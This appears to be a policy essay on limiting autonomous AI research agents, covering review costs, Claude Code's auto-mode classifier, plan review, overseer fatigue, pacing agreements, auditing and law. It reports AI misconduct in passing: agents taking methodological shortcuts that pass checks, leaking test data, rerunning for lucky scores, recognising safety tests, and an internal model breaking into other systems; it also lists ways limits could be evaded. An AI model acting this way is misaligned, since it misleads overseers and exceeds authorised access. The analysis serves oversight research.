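The review is therefore worth the two hours. A better model that makes serious flaws five times rarer would cut the saving to one hour, too little to justify the review. But laboratories use better models for longer jobs, and if a late flaw now wastes 500 hours, the saving is five hours again. So better models do not automatically make reviews pointless, though a laboratory may need fewer of them for each hour of agent work.

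Early review is less valuable if the hours it saves are mostly agents' hours. Running an agent overnight on a bad plan may cost a laboratory less than paying a senior researcher for two hours, so it can be cheaper to let the agent fail and start again. Early review is most worthwhile when a late error would use up scarce computing power or lead people to a wrong decision. A mistaken safety result could do the most damage, but much of that damage would fall on people outside the laboratory, so the laboratory may not take it into account.

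A review also does little good if the reviewer cannot see the error, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues. In the original example, a review that caught 5% of serious errors instead of half would take two hours and save 30 minutes. So a laboratory needs to know how often its reviewers find serious errors, which it could test by planting some.

### Understanding and trust

An engineer can use a faster piece of code without knowing how an agent found it, as long as it passes the tests. Alignment results often have no comparable test. If an assistant reports that a new model has no hidden objectives, the people deciding whether to deploy that model need to know what the evidence rules out and what assumptions it rests on. In their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues made it a core requirement that users should be able to question any step of an explanation and get more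 detail.

They admit that this would not make everything clear. They expect some of their system's predictions to be hard to explain in full, just as a physicist who knows the laws that govern flowing water may still predict its movement by an intuition she cannot put into words. Better models could write clearer explanations, but they could also produce results that take people longer to understand. As long as people decide whether to deploy, they will need to understand those results, and doing so could take more time and effort.

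This is a reason for people to study the evidence and the reasoning behind it. It is a much weaker reason to limit how long an assistant works, because a researcher can examine a finished result as well as one in progress. She may understand the result better if she helped choose the experiments, but she could also ask the assistant to explain them or have a colleague repeat the most important one.

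If a company's managers don't believe its safety team's reports, those reports cannot help them decide whether to release a model, and producing ten times as many would not help either. Human direction can make findings more credible if the researchers can explain why they ran each test and which results they rejected. It adds much less credibility when people approve work they have barely read.

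Better models will not necessarily earn more trust. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes the serious incidents of 2026 largely to the way companies train agents, first to imitate people and then to pursue rewards. He expects such behaviour to become more severe as agents become more capable, unless developers change that training. If he is right, human direction could become more valuable as models improve. But a laboratory could also earn trust through a long record of accurate findings or results that outsiders can reproduce, and neither requires a person to supervise the agent while it works.

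Companies also weigh trust against the wish to stay ahead. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that many leaders of the major laboratories share his concerns, but that firms like Anthropic and OpenAI think they can do good with AI only if they keep up with the most advanced developers. A company that thinks this way has reason to value a trusted safety team, but also to drop the limits that earned that trust once they threaten its position.

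## The case for replacing step-by-step approval with automated checks

A company that drops a limit loses only the protection that limit provided. Claude Code users approved almost every permission prompt, and many had found ways to stop seeing them. If the prompts were catching few mistakes, a laboratory has little reason to defend them and should set limits that are more useful. Software could check each action, so that people could concentrate on the few decisions where their judgement matters. Anthropic has taken this approach with Claude Code's auto mode.

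### How auto mode decides

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. It became the default on most individual and Team plans on 14 August, and most other Claude apps began to follow in the last week of October. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, although organizations with special settings for health data still start with manual approval.

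Anthropic explains that Claude Code first sorts actions by the damage they could do. It can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead unchecked, since the user can inspect and undo them later. A separate model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

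The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and reasons through the case only if it decides to block. Of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5%, while both steps together blocked 0.4%. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. It checks whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task.

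When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

Bringing in a person after every block would recreate the problem with step-by-step approval. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier catches 83% of those, as it did in Anthropic's first tests on real cases. In 10,000 actions, it would block about eight dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be false alarms, which is tolerable only because the agent can usually try again without involving the user.

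### People and the classifier on the same commands

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

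Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers as a second check on the classifier would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943, because the testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 that the classifier missed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so they were more likely to miss a command that the classifier had missed.

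The testers also became less careful during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue only partly explains their approvals, since about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even when they had seen few prompts.

The study has obvious weaknesses. Anthropic paid for it and published it in the announcement of a default it wanted users to accept. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer whose company's database is at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while real mistakes can be harder to recognize. The results show that the classifier does much better than inattentive approval, but not how it compares with a person who reads every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes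 changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had taken a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

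These sessions are not a random sample, so the percentages do not show how often each mode leads to harm. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Users also choose manual approval for riskier work, as the engineer at Gusto does when Claude has access to live infrastructure. That would make manual approval look worse even if it prevented some accidents.

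Regardless of these comparisons, a classifier has the advantage that a company can repeatedly test and improve it. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, tried synthetic attacks on auto mode and recommended changes. After Anthropic improved it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison (2026) points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent evidence about attacks. In the meantime, he is looking for ways to limit agents' access to data and tools that could cause harm.

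### Moving human review to plans

People do seem to pay attention to plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude studies the project and writes a plan, and normally cannot edit the code until the user approves it. The user can let Claude carry out the plan in auto mode, approve the plan but check each edit, or tell Claude how to revise it.

Suppose a job has one plan and 60 actions that need approval. At Claude Code's usual rejection rates, 39% for plans and 3% for single actions, reviewing every action would interrupt the user 60 times and lead to about two rejections. Reviewing the plan would interrupt the user once and be 13 times as likely as reviewing a single action to change what the agent does. The change would probably also matter more, because a user who rejects a plan can correct the whole approach before the agent has done any work, whereas an agent refused a single command may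 just look for another way to do the same thing.

However, the rejection rates do not measure how well people review. A plan is a draft, so rejecting it may only be a request for improvement. People who ask for a plan have probably already decided to read it, whereas most single actions are harmless and deserve approval.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers about their work with coding agents, offers better support for reviewing plans. The most common reason for stepping in, reported by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction. Developers also stepped in over a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), changes that went beyond the request (51%) and, less often, a risky command (34%). An agent that has misunderstood its task can take a series of safe actions towards the wrong goal. A check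 on single commands would allow them all, while a person who read the plan might notice the misunderstanding.

The survey also suggests a drawback of auto mode. When instructions were ambiguous, 57% of the developers wanted the agent to stop and check with them. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to carry on instead of stopping to ask for clarification, unless the user's prompt explicitly relies on such questions. A laboratory that adopts a setting like this may need to tell its assistants when to ask.

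### Whether people would check plans and results more carefully

About half of the developers in the survey said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This supports Anthropic's view of approval prompts, since many developers who review code carefully still approve some actions with little attention.

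But developers struggled with code review too. Half sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents. Only 20% kept or audited records of what their agents had done. Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These findings rely on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and the sample was not designed to represent developers in general.

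Reviewing a plan can also give people too much confidence in the work that follows. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Many of the developers put effort into planning with their agents. One had learned to do so after an agent made an important technical decision but did not retain it, and hours later made a different one elsewhere in the project. But several developers then treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, and hardly any watched the agent work. The developers also tended to accept code that passed its tests without reading it closely. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, where these shortcuts are less risky than in an overnight run.

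In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe what such shortcuts can miss in research. They studied a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents could do ordinary scientific work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method was to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the problem only when it examined how the agent had produced the answer.

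Approving the correct plan would not have prevented this, because the plan would have described averages for every fly. The agent also didn't need to run a dangerous command to make the error. The same researcher warned of another error that would be even harder to see. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between the two kinds without correcting for this, every label shifts by one frame, but the program runs normally and the graph still looks plausible.

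Checking how an agent reached a result can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents working together answered a simple question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read. An experiment that ran all night would produce far more to read. The biologists relied partly on quick visual checks. For example, a walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so if the two lines on a graph of leg movement rise and fall together, a biologist can see at once that there is a mistake. Such checks take little time, but someone has to understand the subject well enough to devise them.

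Spelling out the whole method would leave an agent less room for shortcuts. In a small trial, the laboratory found that the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions than with detailed ones, but the detailed ones cost more to run. The scientists also worried that detailed instructions could provide so much of the reasoning that the agent's success would mean little. A researcher who has to specify every step in advance loses much of the benefit of delegating the work.

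### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Better checks might not be enough if the people who use them gradually lose the ability to judge the work. This is the main concern of the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which summarizes its argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they are least prepared when they are most needed. A researcher who only approves plans may slowly forget how experiments go wrong.

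Mitchell and colleagues would keep some of Anthropic's proposals. They favour automated checks where no human judgement is needed, clear rules about what an agent may do without approval, and review of a complete piece of work instead of each step. But they don't think people can reliably find an agent's mistakes from its final output alone, so they still want people involved while the agent runs. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

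They also describe how training could make the problem worse. Companies often use people's approval to train or evaluate their models. A tired reviewer tends to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training could reward an agent for writing them. The same thing could happen with plans, so a falling rejection rate might mean that agents have become better at writing plans people like.

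Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping reviewers alert by having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, do some of their work without AI, and rotate between tasks. An organization could plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training. The person who approves a result should not benefit from it. These measures take time away from other work, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

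The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for fatigue. The paper reports no experiment of its own, and much of the research it cites concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. The testers in Anthropic's study got worse within a single session, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep. This doesn't show that a year of approving plans would make an alignment researcher a worse judge of experiments. A laboratory could find out by testing its reviewers regularly, and would have good reason to do so before giving up hands-on work.

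### What carries over to alignment research

Auto mode's classifier checks for actions that could destroy something, leak it or go beyond what the user authorized. In alignment research, the serious error is a wrong conclusion, and an agent can reach one without doing anything dangerous. In the earlier example of the researcher trying to reduce sycophancy, a script copied test questions into the training data. Under auto mode's rules, the agent could read the test file and write that script inside the project folder without the classifier checking either action. The classifier would check the command that starts the training, but it would have little reason to block it, because the researcher had asked for training and the command would destroy nothing. It would also have little reason to stop an agent that re-ran a model until it got a lucky score.

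In the invented example, the researcher caught the script because she was approving every action and read it. The tester study suggests that few people would keep doing that for long, so Anthropic's argument that approval prompts protect very little probably applies to alignment research. The automated checks that replace those prompts protect the laboratory's systems, which is still worthwhile. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down training jobs that were running on hundreds of processors inside the company. But this kind of check would not have stopped Claude from drawing the wrong conclusion from those jobs.

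A laboratory could also automate checks for research errors, using a model like the one that reviewed the agents' code in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The model could look for test questions in the training data, check that the agent reports every run, or compare the finished analysis with the approved plan. It would work best on errors that people can describe in advance. It might also miss the same errors as human reviewers, much as the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands.

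Whether automated checks can replace step-by-step approval also depends heavily on whether a score can show that the work succeeded. At the self-driving company Nuro, according to Vorwerck, agents spend the night studying cases that the driving software missed, proposing changes and running experiments, with a score to show whether each change helped. Alignment researchers often have to work out whether a score means what it appears to mean. An agent can raise a model's score on a test for hidden objectives, but a person still has to decide whether a model that passes has no hidden objectives or has learned to recognize the test.

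People are therefore most useful before and after the run. Beforehand, they can decide what result would count against the hypothesis and how the agent must analyse the data, and afterwards they can look for departures from that plan. Suppose an agent works for ten hours on an experiment and a researcher then spends an hour judging the result. Half an hour to approve the plan would lengthen the process from 11 hours to 11.5, an output gap of about 1.05. In the earlier example of two laboratories, with a private cost of 0.05, a laboratory gained from dropping the limits only when the gap exceeded 1.22, so it would do better to keep plan approval. But if a faster agent did its part in one hour, approval would lengthen the process from two hours to 2.5, and the gap would be 1.25. To keep plan approval worthwhile as agents get faster, a laboratory would have to let each plan cover more work.

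## The case that only joint or legally required limits can hold

Even a limit that takes as little effort as plan approval becomes a burden once agents work fast enough. People who favour joint limits accept this, but they think the difficulty comes from acting alone. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each did better when both kept their limits than when both dropped them, so each would gain from a rule that neither could leave.

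Some lab heads describe their own position this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and try to explain why coordination is so hard.

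### What laboratory staff and leaders have asked for

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how much of its AI development it now delegates to Claude. The company wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Scientific American reported. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared the problem to arms control, according to DigiconAsia. Several major laboratories in different countries would have to follow common rules together, and restraint could break down if the United States or China feared falling behind. Anthropic was asking for the ability to pause, though some news reports described this as a call for an immediate pause.

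Employees of several companies made a similar request on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which soon had more than 1,300 signatures. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask for a pause or propose any limits, including limits on agents.

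OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. According to a rough count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, versus 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility, thought the wording was far too soft for the danger it described. Mowshowitz replied that the mild wording let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. The statement is therefore good evidence that many senior people consider it hard to slow down alone, but little evidence of which joint limits they would accept.

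In September, two of the signatories went further. Pachocki wants to turn voluntary company policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A safety bar differs from an autonomy limit because a company that met it could let its agents run as long as it liked. But regulators could make human review one of the conditions.

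Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of continuing access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices and training processes. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

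The second step raises a legal problem, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back production. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter laboratories from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly do good. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Even so, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), issued by sponsors in New York, Illinois and California, urges the laboratories to negotiate a common pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, in addition to whatever governments do.

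### How much information and trust a joint limit needs

A joint limit needs enforcement because each laboratory can gain by breaking it. In the earlier example, a laboratory that secretly dropped its limits while its competitor kept them would get 0.70 instead of 0.50. If auditors catch a violation with probability q and the penalty is F, the laboratory does better to comply when

q × F > 0.20

If auditors catch half of all violations, the penalty must exceed 0.40, which is 80% of what a laboratory earns by complying. If they catch nine in ten, a penalty just above 0.22 is enough. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty would have to be more than twice the prize, which no company could pay.

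Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that have no outside enforcer and can only watch each other. Progress raises a company's profits but also risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Suppose that another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% if its competitor stood still. If the monthly risk of disaster is 2%, the company continues. Once the risk passes 3%, it would rather stop, provided that its competitor stops too. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because either one can stop first, knowing that the other will then have no reason to continue alone.

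But the companies count only their own profits. A disaster would also harm other people, so even two companies that could watch each other perfectly might stop much later than the public would want. Transparency could help them keep to a limit that suits them both, but a stricter one would probably require a law.

In the model, if each company learns too late that the other has stopped, both may race forever, and a disaster is then certain. With faster information both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. Both therefore go past the stopping point, by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

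The companies also need to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company thinks its competitor might be a reckless type that never stops. When trust is low, both always race until disaster strikes. When it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever. In between, either outcome is possible, and faster information can hurt at first because it reduces what a company loses by waiting for the other to stop. Clark concludes in *Import AI 468* that any slowdown would need both shared information and ways to verify it, as nuclear arms control did.

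*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a company that stops can never restart, but a real laboratory can loosen its agents' limits at any time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, lets companies change speed at any time. It shows that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because the longer a company can hide them, the bigger the lead it can build before its competitor can respond. Competitors can't see a laboratory's internal research agents, so a laboratory could loosen those agents' limits months before any product revealed the effect.

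### What a limit on research agents would have to specify

Most of the 2026 proposals would limit computing power or the choice of model rather than how freely an agent may work. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. This would delay when a model could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself.

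Such a rule would also limit autonomy indirectly. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR's recent figures suggest, a model nine months behind the best one has a horizon about one-sixth as long. When the best model can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours, the older one could complete tasks that take about seven. But the older model could still work all night without anyone checking it.

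A rule about autonomy itself might limit how long agents run, how much of their work goes unreviewed, and how much access they have to the systems that train new models.

| What the rule would cap | What an auditor could examine | How a laboratory could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Working time between human reviews | Records of when each job started and which agent or person started it | Split a long run into short ones, or have someone type "continue" |
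| Share of work that nobody reviews | Review records, samples of finished work, planted errors | Approve work unread, or measure "work" in a convenient way |
| Access to training systems | Account permissions, trial attempts to start a training run | Let the agent work through another agent or account that has access |

Access is the easiest of the three to check, because an auditor can look up an agent's permissions and test whether they hold. The test will miss workarounds nobody has thought of, as when Wen and colleagues' agents inferred answers from changes in their scores.

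Run length is harder to check. An agent with an eight-hour limit could save its notes and stop, and a script could start a fresh agent a minute later, as the Ralph loop does. The limit would have to apply to the whole chain of agents since the last human review. The rule would also have to define what counts as a review, or a researcher could reset the clock with a single word.

The share of unreviewed work is hardest to measure, partly because it depends on what is counted. Suppose agents run 100 experiments and a researcher carefully checks five, which used 80% of the computing power. The unreviewed share is 95% if we count experiments but 20% if we count computing power. A rule based on the number of experiments would push her to check many small ones quickly, but she could meet one based on computing power while ignoring a small experiment with an important safety result.

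The other difficulty is that a log records whether someone approved a piece of work, but not whether they read it. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, and in a log their approvals would look the same as careful ones. An auditor could plant errors in the agents' work and count how many the reviewers find, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest companies do themselves. That would measure review quality directly, but the auditor would need to work closely with the laboratory and understand its research well enough to invent plausible mistakes.

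### Computing records, resident auditors and staff reports

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside checks. Each company would log all its computing work, including who owned each job and which data it used. For research jobs, the log would also identify the agent that started the job and any agents or other jobs that it started. An auditor could use these links to reconstruct a chain of agents.

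The company would then classify each job by whether it could improve AI capabilities. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not improving capabilities. A third party would verify the report. In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it.

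They don't think the basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat. Such a company might run forbidden work on computers outside the records, or label capability research as something else. They believe auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means 6% of the company's total computing power, a company allowed to spend 20% on capability research could secretly spend 26%, which is 30% more than the rule permits.

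An error of that size would be tolerable for a rule about large training runs but could make a rule about agents ineffective. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and auditors cannot account for 6% of it. At that rate, the missing $600 million would pay for almost 27 million agent-hours, enough to run about 3,000 agents nonstop for a year. The agents' experiments might need much more computing, but auditors checking computing records would still find a secret training run much more easily than a secret group of unrestricted agents.

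Even so, auditors would need these records for almost any joint limit. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade nearly every rule by doing the forbidden work on computers the auditors cannot see. This would apply to a rule that required monitoring of agents as well as to one that limited their number.

Resident evaluators of the kind Amodei proposes could fill some of the gaps by attending meetings, asking researchers how they review results, and comparing the answers with the logs. A competitor would learn about violations only if the evaluators could report what they found. Anthropic could also withdraw the access it has offered, so the arrangement is self-imposed until a law or contract requires it.

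Employees are probably the best source of information about reviews that are signed off but not actually done, because they know whether their colleagues read what they approve. But they need legal protection to report it. California's SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. A researcher who saw colleagues approving experiments without reading them might not meet either condition if the review rule came from a voluntary agreement between companies.

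### What the law requires now

None of the main laws on frontier AI caps how long a research agent may work inside a laboratory or how much of its work may go unreviewed. The closest requirements concern plans for managing risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the Institute for Progress, that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks that also apply to models used internally. Neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific about automated research, and neither would have required OpenAI to disclose that an internal model had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems.

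SB 53 gives some force to companies' own promises. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that wrote a 48-hour horizon limit into its framework would have to respect it. But the company could replace that framework by publishing a new version and its reasons for the change. The maximum fine is also only $1 million per violation, which is small for a company competing for billions of dollars and far below the penalties in the earlier example.

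The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring and credit, not AI research. The act exempts systems and models used only for scientific research and development, and most research and testing done before a product goes on the market. A company might not be able to claim these exemptions for a model it also sells. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which could include risks from agents, but the act lets them decide how much autonomy to give their own research agents.

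Bills in the US Congress would add reporting requirements. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports about internal models that showed, unprompted, that they could greatly speed up AI research. The provisions Fist and colleagues describe would give regulators some of the information they need to set a limit, but would not set one.

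Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how often people review or intervene in each type of task delegated to AI. Enforcing a cap on unreviewed work would require similar data. However, they recommend keeping this disclosure voluntary and requiring companies to disclose only information about risk management. Their 23 proposals also include a consortium to develop verification technology and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what happens inside it. These are mostly plans for tools that do not yet exist, so a government that wanted to impose a strict limit soon would have to rely heavily on auditors and company records.

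### China and open-weight models

The most common objection is that China would not slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that US policymakers and labs fear a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, though it names no official who makes the argument. Amodei made it himself in a January essay, writing that authoritarian countries would keep going and that he saw no way to convince them to stop. By September he supported global coordination, but only as far as possible.

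Lifland and colleagues reply that limits in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, but American limits would not stop Chinese companies from making their own advances.

A second reply is that a country keeps its lead much longer by slowing down a little than by stopping. Suppose American laboratories are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and both would otherwise progress at the same speed. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead in nine months. If a limit on their agents makes them a quarter slower, they lose three months of progress a year and stay ahead for three years. They could use that time to improve alignment or negotiate with China. But if unrestricted agents make research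 several times faster, a strict limit would slow the Americans by much more than a quarter, and the lead could disappear within a year.

Fist and colleagues would try to extend the American lead with tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, while using existing talks with China to develop common guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. These aims may conflict, because tighter controls could make China less willing to cooperate. But with a larger lead, the United States would lose less by slowing down first.

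Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have very little control over how people use them, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out. A rule for the leading laboratories could not make those users review the models' work. But a person with a capable agent and a few processors cannot train a frontier model, so a limit on the companies with the largest data centres would still cover much of the research that most worries Pachocki and Amodei. The limit would cover less if open-weight models became good enough for a mid-sized company or a foreign government to automate research with them.

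### Whose interests would a joint limit serve?

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June statement. According to The AI Daily Brief, others accused the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* of seeking regulation that would protect their companies, or of asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

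The last accusation is partly fair. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without waiting for a treaty, so competition does not make every pause impossible. But those pauses lasted weeks and followed serious incidents. A lasting limit on research agents would reduce a company's output every day, even when nothing had gone wrong. A rule can also serve a company's interests without being bad. In the two-laboratory example, both laboratories gain from a joint limit, and so does anyone their agents might have harmed.

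It matters more which companies a particular rule would burden. Every company would need logs and auditors, which would be harder for a small developer to pay for than for Anthropic or OpenAI. A ban on using the newest models for research would hold back the leaders more, because they have the most advanced models. Fist and colleagues propose that any new rules should not disadvantage more cautious laboratories or create a regulator that a few companies could use to concentrate power. If a leading company supported only rules that were cheap for itself and expensive for newcomers, that would be better evidence of a selfish motive than the date of a stock market filing.

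### The cost of delay

Slower research also delays benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Investors would also have reason to resist a slowdown, since roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. Pachocki considers defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He says there is now a narrow window to use the best available models to secure critical systems.

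Pachocki himself replies that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Fist and colleagues would move computing power and staff from the riskiest automated research to defence, safety work and wider use of existing models. In Dean and Larsen's example, a paced company uses 51% of its computing power to serve customers, compared with 19% without pacing. Many of those customers could be organizations looking for weaknesses in their own software.

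Amodei adds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of capable agents. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers could learn much more from an extra year or two. This argument is convincing only if alignment research keeps up a good pace during that time. A limit that slowed AI assistants for alignment research as much as it slowed capability research would waste much of the time it gained. A joint rule might therefore have to be stricter for capability work, even though Pachocki describes progress in the two as closely linked.

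## How much more unrestricted agents produce

Every argument about limits depends on the size of the output gap. In the earlier example of two laboratories, each did better by keeping its limits when the gap was 1.1 and by dropping them when it was 3. There is hardly any direct evidence of how large the gap is for alignment research.

In a proper test, a laboratory would give the same model the same alignment problem many times, with approvals or scheduled reviews in half the runs and none in the rest. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which runs were which. Researchers have rarely made this comparison. Most published evidence compares agents with people, or programmers before and after they adopt a new tool. In alignment research, the closest comparisons are side experiments that Wen and colleagues ran while building their team of nine agents.

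### Nine agents, two researchers and one score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model trains a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ideally, the stronger model learns the intended task without copying the weaker model's mistakes. In the main task, both models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

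The score measures how much of the distance between teacher and student the training recovers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy is 80%, and the student reaches 65%, the score is 0.25.

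Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best score was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

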